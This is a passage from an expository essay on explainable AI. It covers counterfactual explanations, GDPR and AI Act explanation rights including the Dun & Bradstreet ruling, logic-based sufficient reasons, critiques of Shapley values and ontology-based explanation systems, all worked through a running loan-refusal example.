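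Esposito adds that people act first and explain afterwards, through separate processes. She therefore sees nothing wrong with one program making a decision and another explaining it. She expects the explanation will usually rely on different information than the model used. She considers it a double standard to insist on seeing a machine's inner workings while accepting ordinary reasons from people.

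This would remove the conflict between accuracy and explanation. The writer David Weinberger had warned that requiring explanations could mean making AI "artificially stupid" so that people could follow it. Esposito replies that the explaining starts after the model has finished, so it cannot make the model worse. On this view, it matters much less whether a readable model would have been just as accurate, a question Rudin examined at length.

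Esposito claims only that a successful explanation lets users make sense of the machine's results. Users may still use the results badly, and the results may still be harmful. She regards misuse and harm as separate problems that explainable AI does not solve.

### What would have changed the answer

Counterfactual explanations, the best-known method that fits this view, came out of a legal dispute. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the binding text contained no such right. The phrase appears only in a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble that helps with interpretation.

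In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Wachter and Mittelstadt, now working with the computer scientist Chris Russell, then proposed a kind of explanation that companies could offer whatever the law turned out to require. It would tell people about a small change to their data that would have led to a different result, to help them understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. In one of their examples, a person who earns £30,000 is told that they would have got a loan if they had earned £45,000.

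Finding such a statement is a search for altered data c that minimises

λ × (f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

Here x is the person's real data, f(c) is the model's score for the altered data c, and T is the score the person needed. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second, d, penalises moving far from the real data. The search increases λ until the altered data score close enough to T. The search uses the model's outputs and needs no description of how the model works. Mittelstadt and colleagues stress that the result is exact, whereas a stand-in model is only an approximation.

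The applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 8 and one missed payment is 16 points short. An income of 46 would have been enough (46 − 16 − 10 = 20), and so would clearing the debt (30 − 0 − 10 = 20). Many combinations would also have been enough, such as an income of 38 and a debt of 4.

Only the distance d determines which of the two changes the applicant hears about, and the person who sets up the search chooses d. If the bank counts pounds, clearing the debt is a change of 8 and raising the income is a change of 16, so the applicant hears about the debt. If the bank counts each change as a share of the input's range, the two tie at 0.16. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell preferred to divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people. If incomes typically differ from the median by 20 and debts by 5, the income change becomes 0.8 and the debt change becomes 1.6,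 so the applicant hears about the income.

With straight-line distance, the answer is instead to earn 3.2 more and owe 6.4 less. All of these statements about the model are true, and nothing in the model makes one of them the right explanation.

The applicant's plans are a better guide. Someone with savings can pay off a debt of 8 tomorrow but cannot easily earn another 16. Someone whose record wrongly shows a missed payment needs to be told instead that an income of 36 would have been enough with a clean record. If the answer mentions only the income of 46, this person cannot tell from it that the bank believes they missed a payment.

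Mittelstadt and colleagues recognise this danger. The person explaining and the person listening may want different things, and a company can, without saying anything false, choose an explanation that discourages people from challenging a decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest giving several varied counterfactuals, which makes it harder to hide an awkward fact, though the company still decides which ones to give. Generating counterfactuals is also technically related to generating adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong.

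### What European law requires

In 2023, Gyevnar and colleagues wrote that there was no case law on whether the GDPR gave a right to this kind of explanation. The Austrian dispute over the €10 phone contract changed that, and it is a good test of whether an explanation can leave out the mechanism. The judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), declares a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure works and of its result.

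The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The judges compared translations of this phrase. The word used for "meaningful" means "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, "relevant" in the Romanian, and "important" in the Spanish and Polish. The English and German words can mean that the information is easy to understand or worth having. The judges decided that all of these meanings apply together. They also held that the right exists mainly to let people give their view of a decision and contest it, which they cannot fully do without understanding the reasons for it.

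An expert appointed by the Viennese court had proposed something closer to full disclosure. Dun & Bradstreet would have had to provide the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the company's explanation, it would also have had to list scores from the six months before and after hers. The European judges, however, did not accept a complex formula as an explanation. A company must find a simple way to convey how it used the person's data, even if the calculation is complex.

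This is very close to Esposito's position. She had quoted the same official guidance that the judges relied on, which says that companies need not disclose the full algorithm. The judges suggested instead telling the customer how different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

But the Court of Justice of the European Union also requires the explanation to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The customer in this case had received a simple, friendly explanation that did not match the decision. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain personal data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested very good credit, but the phone company had refused her because the assessment indicated the opposite. The judges held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the real result and why that result differed from the one it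 had sent her.

The judgment also covers companies that believe an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. They must give the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, which the judges found incompatible with the GDPR. The customer can therefore get a short answer while an official examines the details, which fits the idea that different people need different explanations. Someone may have to examine the mechanism to find out whether the short answer is true.

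The bank could probably satisfy the judgment by telling the refused applicant, in two sentences, that it used their income, debt and missed payment, and that an income of 46 or no debt would have led to a loan. The judges objected to complex formulas, so a plain-language version of the bank's very short formula might also be enough.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right, which lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements (RGPD, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also be based on the output of a high-risk system for a listed use, such as credit assessment. Unlike the GDPR right, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, this one can cover a decision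 that a bank employee makes after looking at a score.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right (Article 86(3)). An AlgoSoc essay written shortly before the EU adopted the Act questioned what the article adds if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but concluded that the new right could still be useful. The GDPR judgment makes that question more pressing. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

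According to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is not among the exceptions. However, a law adopted in July 2026 postponed the rules that classify listed uses as high-risk, and the duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers credit assessment. The right is therefore formally in force, but the rules that define which systems it covers are not, so it is doubtful that a loan applicant could rely on it before December 2027.

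Even then, some applicants may not get an explanation under the Act. Under the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A private bank that launches its model before the rules start and doesn't significantly change the design may therefore have no duty under the Act to explain its decisions. The GDPR right has no such gap, and it is the one applicants can use now.

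### A satisfying answer can be false

The Austrian case also points to the general objection that if an explanation only has to satisfy the listener, a convincing falsehood can succeed as well as the truth. Language models make this a practical concern because they can write fluent explanations of their answers that leave out what produced those answers.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, encountered a version of this problem while trying to write a standard definition for engineers. They compared four earlier definitions, all of which describe an explanation by its effect on the audience. Their first attempt likewise defined an explanation as information that helps a member of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. After working out what explainable systems need in practice, they proposed adding that the explanation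 should be good, which includes being correct.

The addition would be unnecessary if nobody could understand a thing by believing something false about it. Páez, who defends useful falsehoods, cannot assume this. The assumption also makes understanding hard to measure. A questionnaire can show that people feel they understand, but researchers have to know how the model behaves to tell whether those people are right.

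Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it refused them because they moved house recently, although the formula has no input for addresses. The explanation sounds plausible, and the applicant knows enough to respond, object or ask a further question, as Esposito requires. But the applicant could wait a year, apply again with the same finances and get the same refusal.

Esposito also wants explanations to give people some control over what happens to them, and this one gives none. Her comparison with people supports the same conclusion. We accept a loan officer's reasons partly because we can hold the officer to them. If an officer refuses us a loan because of our debt, then lends to someone with the same income and record who owes more, we can ask the officer to justify the difference. We can check a program that generates explanations in the same way only if its statements have to fit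 the model's decisions.

This suggests a stronger version of the view, in which an explanation must describe the model's behavior accurately but need not describe its inner steps. Counterfactual explanations meet that standard. The sentence about an income of 46 is true whether the bank uses the formula or a neural network that gives the same scores, and anyone with access to the model can test it by entering the altered data.

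### Whether people need explanations at all

The philosopher Maya Krishnan accepts that people ask for explanations for a purpose, but she doubts that explanations are the best way to achieve it. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that writers treat interpretability as valuable in itself, when they usually want it as a way to find out whether they are justified in believing a model's outputs, whether the model discriminates, or what to do when it disagrees with an expert.

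There are other ways to pursue all of these aims. A bank can check its predictions against what borrowers later did. An auditor can compare refusals and errors across groups without knowing how the model works. A doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic program can order another test. Krishnan thinks explanations sometimes help, but that they are one tool among several, and that researchers should decide what they want to achieve before choosing one.

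Krishnan's argument is persuasive about reliability and discrimination, where the evidence lies in patterns across many decisions. An explanation of one refusal would be a poor way to discover that a bank treats women worse than men. The argument also applies to some individual complaints. An applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment can use the separate GDPR right to see and correct their data, then ask the bank to run the model again.

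An explanation is harder to do without when someone objects to the rule itself. An applicant who thinks the bank shouldn't treat a student loan like credit card debt can argue this only if they know that the bank counts debt and roughly how much it matters. Accuracy statistics would not tell them that. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, whose work Gyevnar and colleagues discuss, worry on the other hand that a right to explanation could let companies keep making poor decisions as long as they explain them somehow. Both points suggest judging an explanation by whether it helps people get bad decisions changed.

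### Whether a model has reasons to give

Esposito says that an explanation offers reasons, and people often speak of a model's reasons for refusing a loan. Philosophers disagree about whether a model can have reasons, in the sense of things that count in favour of an action from the point of view of whoever acts. Someone's expectation of rain can be her reason for taking an umbrella, while a rusted bolt can only be a cause of a bridge's collapse.

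John Zerilli defends reason explanations in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022). He thinks explainable AI is broadly right to sacrifice completeness, and sometimes realism, to produce explanations people can understand, though critics object to this. We understand other people through their beliefs and desires, without a complete theory of their brains, and he argues that we can approach a network similarly.

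In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Kevin Baum and colleagues argue that a person who acts on a system's recommendation can properly answer for the decision only if they have an explanation of the recommendation. They think explanations that give reasons suit this purpose especially well. A loan officer who sees only a score of 4 can accept it or ignore it. If the officer also learns that the reason for the score is the applicant's high debt relative to income, they can weigh this against something missing from the model's data, such as an inheritance that will clear the debt next month.

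Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that neither of the two main philosophical accounts of reason explanations fits a machine learning model. On one account, a reason is a state or disposition in the agent that leads to the action and involves seeing something as counting in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how anything inside an opaque model could be such an attitude.

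On the other account, giving someone's reason means interpreting what they did so that it looks worthwhile from their perspective. The interpreter must assume that the person has recognisable concerns and beliefs, and must be able to answer further questions accurately, such as what the person thought was good about the action. Graff argues that opaque models and the methods that explain them do not meet these conditions. He would describe the methods' results as causal explanations, and he warns that talk of reasons could give people false expectations and lead them to rely on the systems too much.

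The bank's formula makes Graff's case look strong. The applicant's debt lowered the score because the formula subtracts twice the debt. That subtraction does not resemble an opinion that debt is risky. The bank's managers may hold that opinion, and they can defend it if asked. But if a program learned the number 2 from old records, perhaps nobody ever had a reason for it.

Baum and colleagues can give up the idea that the model has reasons and still keep much of what they want. The loan officer needs to know which facts about the applicant influenced the score, and a causal explanation supplies that. The officer can then decide whether the debt is a good reason to refuse the loan.

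## Explanation as a logical proof from the inputs

Some researchers accept an explanation only if they can prove it. They use programs that reason by strict logical rules to find which of an applicant's details guarantee the model's output, whatever the other details are. These programs need a complete description of the model but no knowledge of its subject, so they would treat the loan formula the same way if its inputs were called x, y and z.

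Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, traces the approach to two teams that began independently. One, which included Adnan Darwiche, borrowed an idea from simplifying logical formulas. The other, which included Alexey Ignatiev and Marques-Silva himself, used abduction, which means reasoning from an observation back to what would account for it. Their definitions turned out to be equivalent. Both teams wanted an alternative to popular methods that offer no guarantees. Marques-Silva mentions an explanation of a refused loan that fitted an approved application equally well.

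### What guarantees the refusal

Let v be the applicant's data, x any possible data, and κ(x) the model's decision on x. A set S of inputs is sufficient if

for every x: if x agrees with v on all inputs in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a sufficient set that would no longer guarantee the decision if any one input were left out. Another sufficient reason for the same decision may still have fewer inputs.

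A contrastive explanation answers the question "why not the other outcome?" It is a set S, again with nothing to spare, for which

there is an x that agrees with v on all inputs outside S, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

To find a sufficient reason, a program can start with all the inputs fixed and release them one at a time. If the decision could then change, the program fixes that input again. Otherwise it leaves the input free.

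For the applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 8 and a missed payment, the program releases the missed payment first. The score can now be 4 or 14, and the bank refuses either way, so the missed payment stays free. Releasing either the income or the debt as well would allow a loan, so the program keeps both fixed. The only sufficient reason for this applicant is {income, debt}. The contrastive explanations are {income} and {debt}, since changing either one alone can raise the score to 20.

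An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason. The missed payment belongs to none, so it is irrelevant to the refusal, even though the formula deducts 10 points for it. Many people would find this odd, because they tend to name abnormal facts like a missed payment first when explaining a decision.

Whether an input is relevant depends on which output needs explaining. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) extends the definitions to numbers by treating two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. To guarantee a score of exactly 4, all three inputs have to stay fixed, so the missed payment is relevant. With a tolerance of 10 points, the missed payment becomes irrelevant again.

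Unlike the search for a counterfactual, these definitions do not require choosing a measure of distance. But the resulting explanations list inputs without showing how much each would have to change. Marques-Silva describes a partial remedy, the "inflated" explanation, which replaces single values with ranges. In the loan case, the applicant could learn from it that the bank refuses everyone who earns 30 or less and owes more than 5.

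### How each kind produces the other

If a set of inputs is sufficient to guarantee the refusal, no change to the other inputs can reverse it, so every contrastive explanation must include at least one input from the set. Conversely, if a set shares at least one input with every contrastive explanation, changing only the inputs outside it cannot reverse the refusal, so the set is sufficient.

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. It is minimal if no member can be removed without losing this property. The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. By the same argument, changing a set of inputs can reverse the decision only if the set includes at least one input from every sufficient reason, so the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.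 Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, credits the idea to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faults.

Three applicants, all with a missed payment, show the pattern:

| Income | Debt | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | {income, debt} | {income}, {debt} |
| 28 | 2 | {income, missed payment} | {income}, {missed payment} |
| 15 | 45 | {income}, {debt} | {income, debt} |

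The third applicant earns too little to get a loan even with no debt, and owes too much to get one even with an income of 100. Either fact guarantees the refusal, so both would have to change.

A few contrastive explanations can produce a huge number of sufficient reasons. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, describe a tree with seven yes-or-no inputs. In one case, changing the seventh input can change the output, and so can changing both inputs in any of three pairs. A sufficient reason must contain the seventh input and one input from each pair, which allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. A larger tree of the same design, with 1,203 nodes, has at least 2²⁰⁰ sufficient reasons for one case. Nobody could list them all, so whoever gives the explanation must again choose which true reason to give.

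### Why a path through a tree is not enough

A logical explanation of a decision tree's output often differs from the path that led to it. Decision trees are a standard example of a transparent model, and reading off that path is the obvious way to explain an output.

Suppose the bank screens applications before applying its formula. Nobody with an income below 20 can reach the required score, and nobody with a debt above 40 can either. Two trees can carry out this screening:

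```
Tree A
income below 20?
├─ yes: refuse
└─ no:  debt above 40?
        ├─ yes: refuse
        └─ no:  go on to the formula

Tree B
debt above 40?
├─ yes: refuse
└─ no:  income below 20?
        ├─ yes: refuse
        └─ no:  go on to the formula
```

In Tree A, an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 45 follows a path with two conditions: an income of at least 20 and a debt above 40. The income condition is redundant, since a debt above 40 guarantees refusal. It is also misleading, because it makes a decent income look like a reason for refusal. In Tree B, the same applicant's path contains only the debt condition.

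For an applicant with an income of 15 and a debt of 45, the path tests income in Tree A and debt in Tree B, even though the two trees give every possible applicant the same decision. The sufficient reasons, {income} and {debt}, are the same for both trees.

A path can contain any number of redundant conditions. If the bank put eight more tests before the last one in Tree A, the path for an applicant who failed only the last test would have ten conditions, nine of them unnecessary. Careful tree-building does not prevent redundancy. Marques-Silva examines a published tree, built by an algorithm designed to find optimal trees, in which six of the eight paths contain redundant conditions. One path tests five inputs although two of them determine the output.

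Lists of rules can have the opposite fault. In another of Marques-Silva's examples, the rule that produces the output mentions inputs 2, 4 and 6. The values of these inputs do not guarantee the output, because an earlier rule could have applied first if inputs 1 and 3 had been different. The values of inputs 3, 4 and 6 guarantee it, whatever the value of input 2.

One objection to extra conditions, even in a small tree, is that a path partly reflects the order in which the tree tests the inputs, and that order doesn't matter to the applicant. Marques-Silva makes a weaker objection, that if redundancy were acceptable, listing every input would also count as an explanation. This goes too far, since people can tolerate one extra condition without wanting a hundred.

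Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that trees which compute the same function have the same sufficient reasons, and that any two classifiers with the same sufficient reasons for every output compute the same function. To check whether two trees are equivalent, their program searches for two paths, one in each tree, that give different outputs but that the same applicant could follow. If there is no such pair, the trees are equivalent. This matters for Rudin's Rashomon set of equally good models because a sizeable share of its trees can compute the same function, which distorts any count of how often good models rely on an input.

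If a neural network replaced the loan formula and made the same decisions, every sufficient reason would stay the same, however the network computed those decisions. Under these theorems, a logical explanation can therefore be provably correct without making the model transparent, because it gives no information about the steps inside the model.

### The case against Shapley values

Many practitioners explain outputs by giving each input a numerical score, most often with SHAP, a program based on Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in the 1950s as a way to divide a group's winnings among its players. For a model with n inputs, the score of input i is the sum, over every set S of the other inputs, of

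w(S) × (average output with S and i fixed − average output with only S fixed)

where w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!. The result is the same as fixing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that input i makes.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argued that Shapley values can be wrong even when computed exactly. Among other failures, an irrelevant input can score higher than a relevant one, and a relevant input can score zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that such misrankings occur for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

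In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) examine a function with four yes-or-no inputs. It behaves like an alarm that sounds only if its switch is on and exactly one of three sensors is triggered. Suppose the switch is on, no sensor is triggered and the alarm is silent. With no sensor triggered, the alarm would be silent whether the switch was on or off, so the switch is irrelevant. Yet the switch has a score of 0.172, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.120 of each sensor, all of which are relevant.

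The switch gets this score because turning it on doubles the average output. The alarm sounds in 3 of the 16 possible settings, and in 3 of the 8 with the switch on. In this case, though, the alarm would be silent whether the switch was on or off.

One possible defence is that the scores have different signs, positive for an input that favours sounding the alarm and negative for one that favours silence. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that the switch plays no part in keeping the alarm silent, and that changing it would not make the alarm sound. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 62% of them, an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one for at least one setting of the inputs. In 12%, an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one whose score has the same sign.

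A better defence is that the two methods explain different things. Shapley values compare a case with the average case, while sufficient reasons show which inputs fix the output. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise this defence themselves in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. They answer that an input which plays no part in keeping or changing an output should count as unimportant. They also prove that no minimal set of changes that alters an output includes an irrelevant input.

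The loan case supports parts of both positions. Suppose incomes and debts are spread evenly over their ranges, half of all applicants have missed a payment, and all three factors are unrelated. If a loan counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the applicant's income scores about −0.40, the debt +0.14 and the missed payment −0.03. The debt has a positive score because 8 is well below the average of 25, so this applicant owes less than most. That is true and could be useful, but an applicant who concluded that their debt was not a problem would overlook one of the two changes that could each get them the loan on its own.

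The defence is weakest in a case from Marques-Silva's 2024 survey. Fixing one input guarantees an output of ½, but that input's Shapley value is zero, while two irrelevant inputs score −0.0625 and −0.25. The zero does not mean that the input has no influence, because fixing it raises or lowers the average output depending on which inputs were fixed before it, and these effects cancel.

Such problems also arise in trees published for other purposes. Huang and Marques-Silva found an irrelevant input ranked above a relevant one in 19.7% of cases for a medical tree, and in 16.8% for a tree that predicts whether fruit is ripe. The mathematics ensures a score of zero only for inputs that never affect the average output, whichever other inputs are fixed, although advocates had promised it for any input without influence. The critics call the scores "fundamentally flawed", but their results justify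 a narrower conclusion, that nobody should use the scores to find out what guaranteed an output or what could change it.

### The cost of a proof

How hard it is to find a sufficient reason depends on the model. Decision trees are easy. On a laptop, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's program took 1.7 seconds for a tree with 1,203 nodes and under four minutes for one with 6,003. Models that add up the votes of many trees are hard to explain in theory, but Marques-Silva reports that modern logic solvers do it efficiently. Neural networks remain the main obstacle.

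VeriX, a program that finds sufficient reasons for a network's outputs, runs a separate check for every input, which is one reason it takes longer on larger images. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) measured this increase in running time. Testing each input with the others fixed, then letting all those that pass vary together, would not be safe. For example, for the applicant with an income of 15 and a debt of 45, changing either one leaves the refusal in place, but changing both can reverse it.

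*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by calculating an upper limit on the combined effect of releasing a batch of inputs. Because the limit is cautious, the guarantee holds, but the explanation may include inputs it does not need. On one traffic-sign recognition network, FAME took 7 seconds per image, compared with 185 for an improved version of VeriX, and gave slightly smaller explanations. It also produced the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network, on a standard set of small photographs.

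The traffic-sign explanations still contained 322 inputs on average, far too many for a person to take in. They also guarantee the output only if each of the other inputs changes by no more than 0.01. Under a similar restriction in the loan example, where the applicant's income could rise by only 1 and their debt fall by only 0.5, they would be refused even with a clean record. The empty set would then be a sufficient reason, so the explanation would contain no inputs.

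Larger networks take much longer. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports about an hour per image for networks with tens of millions of parameters, and only for networks that developers had trained to be easy to verify. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) presents a method that needs far fewer checks because it works on additive models, in which a small separate network handles each input, but reports that the checks do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. Language models with billions of parameters are still far too large for these methods.

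Researchers can shorten explanations by accepting a high probability instead of a guarantee. Under the assumptions used for the Shapley values, 95% of applicants with an income of 30 would be refused, so income alone might serve as an explanation. But the 95% depends on the assumed mix of applicants, while the guarantee for income and debt holds for any mix.

### Impossible applicants and unexplained rules

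The words "for every x" in the definition cover every combination of inputs, including combinations that never occur. Excluding those combinations can change which inputs count as relevant, even though the formula stays the same. Suppose everyone with a missed payment on record still owes at least 1. An applicant with an income of 30 and a missed payment can then score at most 30 − 2 − 10 = 18. These two facts now guarantee refusal, so the missed payment becomes relevant.

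The same problem affects tests of other methods. Anchors, a popular program, reports a short list of inputs that is supposed to guarantee a model's output. In tests that Marques-Silva describes, logic solvers checked its lists for models trained on five datasets. On four of them, more than 80% of the lists failed to guarantee the output, while on the fifth, which concerned lending, only 3% failed. A list failed if it had a single counterexample, even one that described an impossible person. Marques-Silva acknowledges this objection and says that later tests, which ruled out some unrealistic inputs, gave less negative results on average. However, the restrictions came from patterns in the data, which may have exceptions not yet seen.

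The proof that income and debt guarantee refusal takes the model's formula as given, including the rule that debt counts double. Even with a perfect list of possible applicants, the proof would not explain why the model uses that formula. In the pneumonia case, a program might prove that asthma and a few other facts guarantee a low-risk prediction. The proof would be valid, but it would leave out the extra treatment that had kept patients with asthma alive.

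## Explanation as reasoning with knowledge of the subject

The pneumonia model does not include the extra treatment, which is a fact about the hospital. Some researchers conclude that an explanation must use knowledge of the subject, such as medicine or lending, and reason from it to the output. They see a readable formula or a valid proof as only material from which somebody still has to work out an explanation.

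### What readable models leave to the user

Doran and colleagues make this argument about the systems they call interpretable and comprehensible. Readable mathematics and symbols help people construct explanations but don't provide them. For example, the rules in a decision tree show how it reached a decision, but not why those rules make sense.

Users fill the gap with what they already know. Doran and colleagues consider this dangerous because people with different backgrounds can arrive at different explanations of the same decision. Two loan officers could both see from the bank's formula that debt counts double, but the formula doesn't show why. One might conclude that the bank doubts the applicant can afford another repayment, the other that the bank takes borrowing as a sign of carelessness. If the debt is an interest-free loan from a relative, only the first officer has grounds for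 an exception.

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) also uses a refused loan to distinguish reasons from explanations. Telling the applicant that the algorithm returned a "no" gives a reason for the refusal, but Besold and Uckelman argue that this is no better an explanation than telling a child they can't have more candy "because I said so". A reason counts as an explanation only if it is relevant to what the person wants to know, lets them act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true.

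### From symbols to a derivation

Doran and colleagues make a comprehensible system "truly explainable" by adding a knowledge base, which stores explicit statements and rules about the subject, and a reasoning engine, which is a program that draws conclusions from them.

The process starts with a classifier, which can be opaque. Given a photograph, it might output the label "factory" and the names of objects it detected, such as a conveyor belt and a robot arm. The reasoning engine looks up these names in the knowledge base, which might contain the facts that conveyor belts carry goods between stages of production and that production happens in factories. It then searches for a derivation that connects the objects to the label. If it finds one, the system presents it as the explanation, and the user no longer has to work out the connection.

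The knowledge base might contain two rules, that debt above a quarter of income is heavy and that the bank refuses applicants with heavy debt. The applicant's debt of 8 is more than a quarter of their income of 30, so the engine derives the refusal. A further statement, that people with heavy debts more often fall behind on new loans, would explain why the bank has the second rule.

The best argument for the design is that it can explain why debt matters, which the formula, the counterfactual and the proof do not. Everyone who asks gets the same derivation and can dispute a particular step. For example, an applicant might accept that heavy debts are risky but object to counting a loan from a relative as debt.

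Doran and colleagues sketched the design at the end of their paper but did not build or test it. They hoped it would become possible through research on extracting rules from neural networks and on which kinds of rules people can easily follow.

### What the knowledge looks like

Many such proposals store their knowledge in an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them. Confalonieri and Guizzardi, in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, give a small one for a university, which includes these lines:

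```
Researcher ⊑ Person ⊓ ∃hasTitle.PhD
Professor ⊑ Researcher ⊓ ∃hasTitle.Tenured
Professor(Mike)
```

Suppose every researcher is a person with a PhD, every professor is a researcher with a tenured post, and Mike is a professor. A program can derive that Mike has a PhD, although nobody entered that fact. Other statements rule out unintended readings, such as one in which two people supervise each other.

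Confalonieri and Guizzardi see several uses for ontologies in explanation. Developers can use them as a shared vocabulary, including one for describing explanations themselves. Programs can use them to add common-sense links that a user needs, and to choose how much detail to give, because an ontology places each concept under more general ones. For example, a bank could tell an accountant that the problem is revolving credit and tell a layperson that it is debt. An ontology written in a more expressive logic can capture more of what people mean, but a program may then be unable to derive every consequence, or may take too long.

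*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) argues that showing how an opaque model works is useful but cannot by itself produce an explanation that suits a particular person. A doctor who receives an unusual treatment recommendation wants to know what about the patient led to it and whether the reasoning agrees with known biology. Expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could list the rules behind a conclusion but typically did not adapt their explanations to the person asking.

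Chari and colleagues also want systems to record where each piece of knowledge came from. The refused applicant could then ask who decided that debt becomes heavy at a quarter of income, and on what evidence.

Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues go further in *Explaining Explaining*, arguing that a system can explain its actions only if it understands them, which requires a good knowledge base. In their demonstration, two simulated robots, a ground vehicle and a drone, search a flat for a man's lost keys. The vehicle translates his request into concepts from an ontology and looks up its plan for finding lost objects. The plan requires the type of object, its features and where he last saw it. The vehicle knows only the type, so it asks him for the rest. An on-screen panel shows this reasoning in plain English.

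The panels therefore let people read why the robot asked its question, and the explanation is true because the plan caused the question. The panels do not cover the parts that rely on machine learning, such as the control of the robots' movements. Nirenburg and colleagues propose using machine learning only for tasks that need no explanation. That works for moving a wheel, but it would rule out using a learned model to predict who will repay a loan. They also demonstrate the panels without measuring whether the panels help people.

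### What the systems of 2026 do

Most recent work keeps the learned model and adds knowledge to it. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, predict whether intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. They gave four kinds of model 18 pieces of information about each patient, then added information from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that arranges clinical concepts in a hierarchy. In tests on 3,951 stays, the AUC rose from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.

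To explain a prediction, NEURON computes Shapley values and passes the highest-scoring inputs to a language model, along with clinical thresholds, SNOMED concepts and the patient's notes. The language model turns these into a short narrative. Over 30 runs, a second language model gave the narratives an average rating of 0.807 out of 1, compared with 0.558 for the Shapley values written out as text.

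Faithfulness contributed almost nothing to this gain. The second model's rating for helping a clinician make sense of the case rose from 0.270 to 0.793, while its rating for faithfulness rose only from 0.753 to 0.761. By these ratings, the added knowledge made the explanations more useful but hardly improved them as accounts of the prediction. No clinicians took part, and the narratives sometimes contained invented details. In some runs, a smaller language model listed drugs that the patient was not receiving.

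Part of the medical knowledge also remained unreadable. The system condenses a patient's position in the SNOMED hierarchy into 32 numbers, which help the prediction but don't correspond to anything a doctor could name. Chandrasekaran and colleagues combine them into a single factor in the explanation.

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) uses knowledge differently, by letting people state their own circumstances while they question a model. It works on decision trees. It turns each path through a tree into a set of inequalities, adds the user's statements as further inequalities, discards any combination that contradicts itself, and returns what remains as the answer. This technique is called constraint logic programming.

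The bank's formula fits this format. For people with a missed payment, the bank lends if income minus twice the debt is at least 30. An applicant might say that the missed payment will stay on their record, that their debt will not rise above 8, and that they can earn at most 36. They would then qualify with an income between 30 and 36 if their debt is at most half the amount by which their income exceeds 30. At an income of 36, for example, they would have to cut their debt to 3. The applicant learns the whole range of options open to them, whereas a single counterfactual might have been an income of 46, which they cannot reach.

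If the model is not a tree, REASONX reasons about a tree trained to imitate it, so Rudin's objection to stand-ins applies. In tests on four credit datasets and one income dataset, small trees that imitated a whole model matched between 77% and 98% of its decisions. The program can sample 10,000 cases that fit an answer and report how often the original model's decision matches it, to show how far the answer holds for that model.

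State and colleagues also compared REASONX with DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. On the income data, with no restrictions on the answer, the closest change REASONX found was much smaller on average (a distance of 0.065, against 0.82 or more for DiCE). REASONX found no answer in 4% of cases, while DiCE always found one. They have not yet tested whether people find REASONX helpful.

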